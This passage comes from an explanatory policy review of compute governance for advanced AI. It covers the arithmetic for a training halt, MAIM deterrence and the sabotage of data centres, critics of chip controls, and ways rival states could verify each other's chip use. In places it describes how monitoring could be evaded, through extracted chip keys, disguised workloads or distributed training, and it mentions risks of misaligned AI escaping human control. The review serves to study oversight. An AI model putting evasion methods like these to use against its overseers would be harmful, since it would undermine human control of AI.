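| What matters | Yearly risk while waiting | AI risk that justifies a 30-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of civilisation (Carlsmith) | 0.1% | Above 3% |
| People now alive (Carlsmith) | 0.75% | Above 20% |
| People now alive (Bostrom) | 2.5% | Above 53% |

The 10% risk of extinction that Scher and colleagues consider sufficient would justify a 30-year halt only in the first row. The case for waiting that long therefore depends on caring about future generations or, as MIRI does, on thinking the present risk is much higher than 10%. The calculation also rests on two assumptions that could be wrong: that 30 years of research would make superintelligence safe, which favors a halt, and that safe superintelligence would abolish every other danger, which favors proceeding.

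The harm from waiting could also change during the halt. Existing AI might reduce it by helping doctors save more lives, while better tools for engineering diseases would increase it. Carlsmith warns that a demand for formal proof of safety, or for near-universal agreement among experts, could prolong the halt after waiting had become more dangerous than resuming training.

### Breakout time and dismantling the chip industry

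MIRI's draft leaves most AI chips running, so a country that expelled the inspectors could quickly return to large-scale training. One million H100s at half speed could complete the earlier 90-day training run in less than three days. Breakout time would therefore depend mainly on how much research was still needed to get from the best permitted AI to superintelligence. Nobody knows how long that research would take, but halting early and banning research would each leave more of it to do.

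Scher and colleagues considered going further and having governments shut down the existing chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others much longer to intervene. They decided against this because existing AI is useful and they expect inspectors to be able to track the chips. Their draft does let the Executive Council limit chip production, so that a huge stock doesn't build up during the halt. They also mention stronger safeguards similar to Plan A's, such as mutual kill switches or data centres in third countries.

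The narrow supply chain would make dismantling practical. Governments could destroy the few machines that can make the most advanced chips, and the equipment needed to build more of those machines. The stock of AI chips would then gradually shrink even if governments destroyed none of them, because most chips last only a few years. But people would lose AI services they already rely on, governments would probably have to pay enormous compensation, and some of the same production lines also make chips for phones.

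Dismantling would also make any hidden chips more valuable. A covert project with 100,000 H100s would have a tiny share of the world's compute under Plan A, but it might have the world's most powerful AI cluster after everyone else had destroyed their chips. Other countries could not quickly build a rival system, so they would have to find the project and stop it. Dismantling is therefore safest if inspectors have found nearly all the chips. If they haven't, it may be safer to keep the known chips where other countries can watch and disable them.

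## Deterrence through visible data centres and controlled chips

Rival states might also restrain each other without signing a deal. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the United States and China can each wreck the other's most ambitious AI projects, and that knowing this could make both hold back. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Plan A's threat to destroy new data centres would enforce a signed deal, whereas MAIM could begin with the spies, hackers and missiles that states already have.

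### How the threat would work

The argument starts from the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence would endanger its rivals' survival. It might invent weapons that overcame their defences, perhaps even their nuclear forces. If the state lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. A rival therefore has reason to stop the project even if it trusts the other government's intentions.

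Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. This could turn a small lead into a huge one. If it made the leader's research ten times faster, the leader would make as much progress in six months as its rival would in five years.

The next premise is that rivals can detect such a project and sabotage it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that frontier AI needs data centres that are too big and too hot to bury easily. They add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A worried state could begin with espionage and covert sabotage, then move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step on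 this "escalation ladder" gives the other side a chance to back down.

The expectation of sabotage is supposed to discourage governments from starting a project, because they gain little from paying for one that their rivals will ruin. Under MAIM, rivals threaten to stop the project before anyone finishes it, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. MAIM therefore doesn't require weapons that survive a first strike, or proof of who carried out the sabotage.

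Large, concentrated stocks of chips make the threat of attack credible, but the state making it needs few chips of its own. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American projects, because it can't compete in AI.

For MAIM to last, states would have to keep their own data centres exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want states to help rivals distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. Delaney notes that someone who favours MAIM might oppose the strongest cybersecurity, because a rival that can spy on and hack a project has less need to bomb it. But weak security would also make the model's weights easier to steal.

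### Keeping chips from people who cannot be deterred

Threats to data centres cannot deter a terrorist group that has none. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore combine deterrence with nonproliferation, keeping the most capable AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They compare AI chips to the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons, and argue that governments should know where the chips are and stop them from reaching rogue actors.

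Sellers and owners would report sales and transfers, giving officials a running record of who holds which chips. Chips would also confirm their own location, and could stop working if someone moved them to a place the government had not approved. One way to check location is to have a trusted server send a chip a message and time its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

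10 × 200 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away.

This is a coarse check, but with servers in several places it can often show that a chip is still in the right country. It can't show who is using the chip, so inspectors would also make end-use checks, visiting buyers to confirm that they still have the chips and are using them as declared.

These measures are better at preventing a rogue actor from training a frontier model than from running an existing one, because running a model takes far fewer chips. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also want companies to protect their model weights from theft and build safeguards into their models.

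The United States and China may find it easier to agree on chip tracking than on MAIM itself, because neither government wants terrorists to have dangerous AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race and finds that shared dangers, such as misuse and misalignment, could lead rivals to cooperate on nonproliferation. However, chip tracking would also help the United States keep chips from China, which gives China a reason to distrust such an agreement.

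### Whether rivals would feel threatened enough

A country with nuclear weapons is hard to dominate. Delaney observes that a government can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that even an ingenious attack would probably leave some warheads usable, perhaps dozens. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, also includes a debate about whether AI would alter the nuclear balance. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could keep up by stealing American models.

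In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND thinks the danger of sudden domination is small. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. Scientists would still have to test its discoveries, and factories would have to make the weapons. So there might never be a moment when one country could suddenly overpower the rest.

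Deterrence depends more on what governments believe than on who is right. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see AI as a gradual competition and don't expect a sudden defeat. A government that held this view would have no reason to risk a war over an American data centre, so the threat would be empty even if the danger of sudden defeat were real. Delaney expects Chinese leaders to become more worried as AI improves, and gives a 70% chance that they will expect to lose nearly all their power if only the United States has superintelligence.

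### Seeing a dangerous project in time

Governments would also have to know when to act, and Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that they would often get this wrong. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but they learn little about new algorithms that way. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than leading American ones.

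This kind of progress is the hardest case for MAIM. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as in the estimate discussed earlier, a project that needs one million H100s today will need 125,000 in two years. By then there might be many data centres of that size, and a rival would not know which one to worry about. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI-assisted inspections in case AI development comes to need less compute. Arnold objects that the tools don't exist yet, while Hendrycks and Khoja see promising early work.

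False alarms could be common even if intelligence agencies were fairly good at their job. Suppose that 5% of the large projects they examine are truly close to superintelligence. The agencies recognise 90% of these, but also raise the alarm about 10% of the harmless ones. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%.

About two out of three alarms would be false. Waiting for better evidence would reduce mistaken attacks, but the rival might finish in the meantime.

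A clear red line would reduce the guesswork. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw it at an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs builds the next generation on its own. Wildeford and Delaney reply that a country could approach superintelligence gradually, without taking any single step that would justify an attack. Even insiders struggle to tell how far this automation has gone. METR needed extensive access to Anthropic to judge it, and a foreign spy agency would have to judge it from outside.

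Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. This is a fair point about blatant attacks, but it is less reassuring about automated research, which AI companies have strong commercial reasons to increase gradually.

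David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025) proposes that states threaten to respond much earlier, when a rival makes advanced chips or gathers them in large data centres. This earlier threshold would be easier to monitor and would give states more time to respond. But it would mean giving up some benefits of advanced AI. The United States and China also already have large AI data centres, so the threshold would have to apply to further growth or require them to shut some down.

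The time available also depends on how long a recursion takes. Abecassis fears it could take days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. Climbing the escalation ladder slowly is safer but uses up that time. If a state spent three weeks on each of four steps, from covert sabotage to wider hostilities, it would need 12 weeks, nearly all of a three-month recursion.

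Inspections would give earlier warning, and Hendrycks and colleagues think states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis considers this circular, because the threat is not credible until a state can see whether its rival has crossed the line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can start with ordinary espionage and build up to inspections.

### What an attack would achieve

A single huge data centre is the easiest target. Missiles could destroy it in a day, and the owner might wait many months for new chips. Quieter attacks do less damage. If hackers corrupt a training run, its developers can restore a copy saved before the attack. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, but it probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Cutting off the electricity may not shut a data centre down either. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley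 and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power.

If an attack disables a share *s* of a project's chips and the rest keep working, a training run planned for 90 days will take 90 ÷ (1 − *s*) days.

| Share of chips disabled | Length of the training run |
|---|---|
| 11% | 101 days |
| 50% | 180 days |
| 90% | 900 days |

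An attack as limited as Stuxnet would thus delay the run by only 11 days. The attacker would have to disable most of the chips to delay it by years.

Spreading the chips over many sites makes them harder to attack. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued in 2025 that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. But the attacker would not need to hit them all. If a project used 20 equal sites, destroying 18 would lengthen a 90-day training run to 900 days.

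A company with far more chips than it needs could absorb even that. If OpenAI lost 98% of the computing power it had at the end of 2025, it would still have the equivalent of about 35,000 H100s, enough to finish the 90-day run on 20,000 H100s from the earlier example in under two months. Building superintelligence may take vastly more compute, but nobody knows how much, so an attacker can't be sure how many chips it has to destroy.

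A hardened site, perhaps deep underground, might withstand both hackers and conventional missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja think a project protected this well would fall behind because of the time and money required. They would also treat the construction as evidence of hostile intent, which could justify a stronger response. A rival therefore has a reason to strike before the site is ready, when the owner may still be years from superintelligence. Once it is ready, the rival has only extreme options left, such as one Delaney mentions, exploding nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere. This could set AI back by years but would also damage power grids and electronics across the United States.

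Abecassis has seen sabotage cause only limited delay in tabletop exercises, where people play the governments in an imagined AI crisis. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. Sabotage did not halt AI development in any of the exercises Abecassis had encountered. The sample is small, and the players had to guess how well sabotage would work.

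### Whether the threat prevents a race or starts a war

In their 2025 critique for RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr also question whether the expectation of sabotage would deter a state. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or continues and is attacked, so it may decide to continue and risk an attack.

Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 units to a government and that trying to build it costs 1. If rivals stop the project with probability *p*, and the government loses only what it spent, trying is worth

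100(1 − *p*) − 1,

which is positive unless *p* is above 99%. Now suppose the rivals also punish the attempt, at a further cost of 10. Trying is then worth 99 − 110*p*, and a 90% chance of being stopped is enough to deter the government. With a punishment of 100, the necessary chance falls to about 50%. The numbers are invented, but they show why unreliable sabotage tempts states to add threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Those are also the threats most likely to lead to war.

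Even a limited attack could escalate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review said the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but this happened during an existing conflict and outside American territory, so it is weak evidence about how Washington would respond to a peacetime strike on American soil.

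Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence. They say frightened states would consider sabotage anyway, and that an agreed escalation ladder with regular communication would make sabotage less chaotic. In their view, MAIM can be useful even when it fails to deter, since a state that expects attacks must spend money on defence and may avoid the riskiest research. The case for regular communication is strong, but a declared policy of sabotage could make each side more suspicious, and the RAND critics feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

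Delaney's review of the debate assigns rough odds. In addition to the 70% chance that China comes to expect near-total loss of power, it gives a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%.

Delaney treats the three as largely independent, while acknowledging that China would be less likely to attack if it expected fierce retaliation.

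Researchers at RAND have proposed nearly the opposite approach to data centres. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry and defences against AI-enabled weapons. An attack is less tempting when it is unlikely to work, which is partly why nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike helped keep the peace during the Cold War.

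Resilience does not slow AI, however, and Frelinger and Mueller do not intend it to. It suits a government that fears a war over AI more than losing control of AI. A government with the opposite priorities has reason to avoid it, because hardening American data centres would remove one of the few ways to stop a reckless project from outside. Beijing might also take the construction itself as the start of a bid for dominance.

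## The case for relying little on control of compute

All the strategies described so far use control of chips, or the exposure of data centres, to slow AI development somewhere. Critics of these strategies would put most of the effort into other approaches, but they disagree about which ones.

Some would focus on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that dangerous AI abilities will spread whatever governments do, so the lasting answer is better defences. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, worries more about superintelligence than they do but also puts defence first. His "defensive acceleration", described in *d/acc* (2025), means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving more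 power to central authorities.

Other critics accept that superintelligence could be catastrophic, but expect most of the reduction in risk to come from alignment research (work on making AI pursue the aims its makers intend) or safeguards inside companies. Greenblatt's preference for Plans C and D is close to this view, since neither requires much control over other people's chips. Scher and colleagues note that OpenAI's former team on controlling superintelligence hoped to have AI do the alignment research, and that a team at Anthropic still hopes to.

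In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written around mid-2025, the technology analyst Paul Triolo argues that chip controls aimed at China have deprived the world of the cooperation that AI safety needs.

These critics draw on four premises, though not all of them rely on every one:

1. Control of compute reaches only part of the risk.
2. It weakens over time.
3. It concentrates power.
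4. Effort spent on it displaces better work.

The arguments about how much of the risk compute controls address and how quickly the controls weaken are empirical. The argument that they concentrate power is partly empirical, but it also depends on how much concentrated power people should accept for a lower risk of extinction, which is a question of values. The argument about displacement also involves both evidence and values, because it depends on what governments would otherwise do and on which harms matter most.

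### Harm that needs few chips

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing. An attacker might use AI to read employees' public posts, choose a target and write an email persuading that person to give away a password. Each task is innocent by itself, so the requests to the model don't reveal the crime, and a company renting out the chips would know even less. The employer can still stop the attack with email filters, secure browsers and staff training. Similarly, someone building a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and governments can screen orders and track dangerous materials whether or not the attacker used AI.

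*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) sorts such measures by when they act. Avoidance discourages dangerous uses of an ability that has already spread, defence blocks or limits the first harm, and remedy reduces the damage that follows. For AI-assisted fraud, avoidance might be a criminal penalty, defence a bank's check on unusual payments, and remedy a refund for the victim. The paper predicts that society will need more of these measures as smaller and smaller groups become able to train advanced systems.

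In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available abilities are at most a few months behind the frontier. The open-weight lags given earlier, roughly three to ten months, are broadly consistent with this. If restrictions delay wide access by only that long, the urgent task is to prepare for when everyone has these abilities. But these lags were observed while the leading companies kept advancing and others followed. If an agreement stopped everyone from training more capable models, followers would have no new advances to copy. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments could achieve the coordination this would take.

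### The work that compute control might displace

A government that relies on keeping dangerous models scarce may neglect to prepare for their spread. If someone then leaks a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one, hospitals and power companies will face attackers before they are ready. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to help such organisations use AI to search their own systems for flaws, and to pay outsiders who report flaws. They point out that for years automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders had better access to their own systems and made the tools a standard form of protection.

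For people who put alignment first, the concern is that work on compute governance takes effort away from safety research. Even the AI Futures Project thinks governments are unlikely to adopt anything like Plan A, so researchers will probably have to manage without such a deal. Carlsmith agrees that technical research is worthwhile with or without a slowdown, and rejects the view that people concerned about safety should work only on restraint. But a low chance of success doesn't show that work on restraint is wasted. Its value depends on how much a little more of it would improve the odds of a good outcome, compared with the same amount of work on safety research.

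There is little evidence that compute policy takes effort away from defence. Kapoor and Narayanan largely blame America's weak investment in resilience on a government that struggles to pass laws, allocate money and coordinate its agencies. The government would have these problems even if nobody regulated chips. They also suggest that restrictions on AI companies tempt officials because the president can impose them without Congress. An easy policy could plausibly crowd out a harder one this way, but this is a conjecture about officials' motives.

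### Lost cooperation with China

Triolo's argument is partly historical. People first proposed compute governance as a way to keep anyone from misusing advanced AI, but in 2021 and 2022 American policymakers increasingly used it against China, and the export controls of October 2022 followed. Triolo thinks the shift made it much harder to agree on shared safety rules, which cannot work worldwide without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. The shift also raised the risk of war, in Triolo's view. If Beijing believes that American companies are close to a decisive advantage using chips made in Taiwan, it may take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise consider.

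Triolo proposes regular talks between the two governments on advanced AI, perhaps with eased controls on inference chips to build confidence. He also proposes that Chinese companies join the industry's safety forums and that developers everywhere eventually publish their model weights. Publishing weights would let each country see what the other had built, but it would also give dangerous models to anyone who wanted them. A government could adopt the other proposals without supporting the publication of weights.

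The argument is strongest against the plan to widen an American lead, which requires restrictions on China alone, and much weaker against Plan A, under which both countries accept the same limits. Buterin makes this distinction explicitly, saying that if governments have to limit anyone's computing power, they should limit everyone's on equal terms.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also criticises chip controls, but for being easy to get around. Smugglers evade them, developers find methods that need less computing power, and countries increasingly compete over how widely they use AI as well as over the best model. Chatham House would keep export controls and add three layers: thresholds on training compute, limits on who can run which queries on a model, and identity checks on cloud customers. A developer that evades one layer would still face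 the others. At least two of these layers are forms of compute governance, so this is a case against relying on export controls alone.

### Concentrated power

Restricting who may build AI leaves fewer companies building it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that many products would then depend on the same few models, so one flaw would expose all of them, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers inside those companies could study the best models closely. Buterin adds that governments usually exempt their own armed forces from safety rules, although a military project may be the most likely source of a disaster.

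Carlsmith thinks concentrating power is one of the main ways slowing AI could do more harm than good, but that the danger varies greatly between plans. A company that drops out of the race gains no power over others. A domestic regulator needn't control any AI either. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft without building them, and several manufacturers still compete. The danger is greater if governments merge AI development into one project, or if one country uses military superiority to impose limits on the rest. International agreements tend to encourage such arrangements because, as noted earlier, rivals may have no neutral regulator.

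Scher and colleagues reply that continuing on the current path is worse. Whoever first built a superintelligence that obeyed them might gain unrivalled power, and under present conditions this group could be as small as one to ten people, with little public oversight. A halt would give countries time to prepare better institutions. This is a good reason to compare compute controls with what would happen without them. But more time wouldn't necessarily help. Carlsmith observes that although technical knowledge seldom gets worse, power could become more concentrated during a pause.

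Relying on company safeguards concentrates power as well. Anthropic helped defenders without any control over chips by giving Mythos Preview only to selected partners. But Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) objects that a private company with limited staff was deciding which critical systems to protect first, and that the people who would suffer from its mistakes had no say.

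Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from political principle that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They count forecasts of AI catastrophe among these beliefs because the forecasts lack a sound basis and often differ by orders of magnitude. Better evidence could change how the principle applies to AI, but it can't show whether the principle is right. The principle also supports some limits on developers, since someone who expects superintelligence to be deadly can reasonably refuse to let a company take that risk for everyone.

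### Whether defenders can keep up

The most serious objection to relying on resilience is that some attacks may take far fewer resources than any defence against them. Scher and colleagues cite biological weapons as a possible example and expect superintelligence to produce others, perhaps including new methods of psychological manipulation. Even where defenders eventually win, as they may in cybersecurity, attackers could have capable AI before defenders have fixed all the important systems.

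A simple model shows how time and effort combine. Suppose defenders repair a share *r* of the remaining dangerous flaws each month. After *t* months, the share left is

(1 − *r*)ᵗ.

If defenders repair 10% of the remaining flaws each month, 73% are left after three months and 28% after a year. If they repair 30% each month, 34% are left after three months. With these invented numbers, tripling the pace of repair helps nearly as much as nine more months of preparation. Resilience policy raises the repair rate, *r*, while slowing AI raises the time available, *t*, and a government can do both. If there is no workable defence against a weapon, *r* is zero, so extra time doesn't help defenders and limits on AI protect people only while the limits last.

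Defenders may also have less warning than they expect. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well AI can write attacks, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. An organisation that had planned its repairs around the trend would have had about seven months less to make them than it expected. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the transition may be rough, and recall that early internet worms briefly gave attackers an overwhelming advantage. They think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now.

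Nobody yet knows how well most proposed defences would work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested" and finds the balance between attack and defence uncertain. This weakens the case for relying on resilience alone, but not the case for funding more of it.

### Using compute control to give defenders time

Buterin changed position in response to critics who pointed out that the world could build good defences in fifty years but might have only about five. Buterin now favours making people legally liable for harm done with AI. Owners of equipment that an AI hijacks would also be liable, which would give them a reason to secure it. If liability proved insufficient, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment.

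The length is realistic even if algorithms keep improving. At the rate used earlier, with compute needs halving every eight months, developers left with a tenth of their computing power would need

8 months × log₂ 10 ≈ 27 months

to make up for the loss. A two-year pause would therefore end before better methods had fully offset the cut. But Buterin considers this only a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop about five years later. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI* reports that Buterin still preferred an emergency "pause button" when the US senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large data centres.

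Partial control can therefore be useful even to someone who expects it to fail eventually. Carlsmith thinks limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference, and Scher and colleagues, who want a much longer halt, concede that five years might reduce the risk substantially. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and call chip export controls "a modest intervention". They object mainly to the further powers governments would need once mild restrictions stopped working, such as the power to require licences for research or ban open-weight models.

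Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals would make later restrictions harder to impose. They support open models and wide access to AI for defence, while acknowledging that both might make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, but a government can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded. These proposals therefore deserve more caution than better software security or screening of biological orders, which would help whether or not the restrictions prove necessary.

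### What would change the critics' minds

In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 essay written with Kokotajlo and others, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their view will have failed if "strong AGI" arrives within a decade, meaning AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as the best humans. They also think they are more likely to be wrong if AI repeatedly improves itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects such self-improvement within two to ten years and calls it the main disagreement between the two sides. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions partly because AI has so far tended to help defenders in cybersecurity, so a lasting shift in favour of attackers would weaken their case.

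Some evidence has already gone against them. The Asterisk essay predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science by itself in early 2029, but AI was producing groundbreaking results in mathematics by 2026. The forecasters who expect rapid progress made the same mistake, so it is clearer evidence against slow timelines than for either side's policies. According to a commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, Narayanan would significantly revise this view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. AI agents have since improved greatly, but without a required level of reliability, it is hard to judge whether they pass this test.

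People who put alignment first have no comparable agreed test, but their plan depends on conditions researchers can examine. Scher and colleagues point out that the plan requires the first very capable AIs to be able to solve alignment problems quickly, and either to share their makers' aims or to do useful work under human control even if they don't. Repeated failure on either point would be strong evidence against relying on them, as would a company releasing a model after its own safeguards had failed. In the Asterisk essay, both sides already agree that evaluations often miss misaligned behaviour and that alignment should not be the only defence.

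If Triolo is right, China should cooperate more when the United States eases its controls. Chatham House reports that the Trump administration has allowed exports of some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, yet observers still saw the two countries moving apart on AI governance in the summer of 2026. This is weak evidence against Triolo, because Congress was trying to tighten the controls at the same time and Beijing had little reason to expect the change to last. Several years of stable, looser controls without serious safety talks would be much stronger evidence. Chatham House makes a different prediction, that developers will find ways around any single control. It would count against this prediction if China kept falling further behind under export controls alone.

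## Whether rival states can verify how each other's chips are used

Under Plan A or MIRI's halt, the United States and China would have to check each other's chips without relying on trust. Inspectors would need to find the chips, confirm that declared chips are doing only what their owners say, and make sure that no large group of undeclared chips is running. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the methods in eight published proposals by these tasks. It finds that the proposals concentrate on declared chips, although the search for undeclared ones is likely to fail first.

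### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track. Besides the chokepoint at TSMC, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced chips need, so governments could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre. Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 such methods in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and judged that a chip registry needs engineering work but no new research. Investigators can already use customs data to look for smuggling routes.

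Chips already in use are harder to trace. Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which includes only large sites, covers only 15% of the chips. Governments could do much better by ordering companies to disclose their records, but few honest records exist for smuggled chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found Chinese online listings that implied a stock of around 100,000 export-controlled H100s.

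Inspectors could immediately start counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to show whether anyone removes chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many sites.

The timed location checks described earlier would reduce the need for visits. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers could run them for several years for less than $1 million. Their weak point is that each chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could have a different machine answer from the approved place. The software is nearly ready, but building chips that could protect their keys from a determined state still requires research.

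### Checking what declared chips are doing

In what researchers call compute accounting, the owner of a data centre would log every job its chips ran, as in the domestic audits described earlier. Inspectors would check that the jobs ran as described and that the log covered nearly all the chips' time. If both were true, the owner couldn't have had enough computing time left for a forbidden training run.

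The permitted error depends on how strict the agreement is. In a year, 100,000 H100s running at half speed perform

100,000 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

If inspectors can't explain 5% of that, the gap is about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 80 times MIRI's limit on a training run. To enforce MIRI's limit at this one site, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.06% of the computation. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both set their upper limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, so a 5% error at a site this size would be tolerable under either proposal.

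Inspectors could check the log by repeating parts of the training run. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model and computes a hash of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy. The developer gives inspectors the hash and keeps the copy secret. Later, the inspectors pick some stretches of the run at random. The developer takes the saved copies and data for those stretches to a neutral data centre that both countries guard. Computers there confirm that the hashes match, repeat the training and compare the result with the next saved copy, without showing the model to anyone.

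This could catch cheating with little repeated work. If the developer had faked 1% of the stretches and the inspectors re-ran 300 of them, the chance of finding at least one fake would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

However, a re-run can't show that the declared code and data are what they seem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists spotting code and data designed to fool the check as an open problem. Nobody has built a neutral data centre for these checks.

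Inspectors would need other equipment to check that the log is complete. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared jobs. Sensors could measure power use, which inspectors would use to estimate how much work the chips had done in total. Baker and colleagues think engineers could fit some versions of both to existing data centres. Power use alone reveals little about the kind of work, since a climate simulation can look much like AI training. Software that also analyses network and memory use has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work.

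Some chips can also produce a signed statement of what they ran. Nvidia's H100 does this with a feature called confidential computing, which seals off code and data even from the machine's owner. Ansari reported in April 2026 that the feature did not yet work across many chips at once, which frontier training would require. Researchers have repeatedly broken into Intel's older version of the technology.

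Even a secure American chip might not satisfy China, which would have to trust that Nvidia had built nothing else into it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that nobody can fully examine a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. The report describes separate monitoring devices as more promising, because they can use older and simpler technology that the two countries could manufacture together.

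### Limiting chips to inference

Inspectors would have less to check if the hardware could serve existing models but not train large new ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a model's text inputs and outputs, but training a large model across several groups would require them to exchange far more data.

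Suppose each group can send 10 megabytes a second. At four bytes for each fragment of text, that is 2.5 million fragments a second, probably more than 128 H100s could produce. But a full update to a model with a trillion internal numbers, at two bytes each, would take

2 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 200,000 seconds,

or about 56 hours. Conventional training exchanges updates every few seconds.

Newer training methods exchange updates much less often. In the distributed project INTELLECT-1, the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes, which is long enough for the slow connection to carry an update for a model with about 11 billion parameters. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Limiting connections to this speed would therefore block the largest models but not smaller ones, and better methods could weaken the limit further.

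Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could impose such limits with minor changes to existing technology and without seeing any code. Ansari agrees that limits on outside cabling are fairly close to ready, but considers limits built into the chips speculative.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

A large AI project needs many people, any of whom might report it. Governments could offer whistleblowers and their families rewards, anonymity and asylum. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview staff, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and compare their accounts. Lie detectors are too unreliable to settle anything, but could help inspectors decide where to look next.

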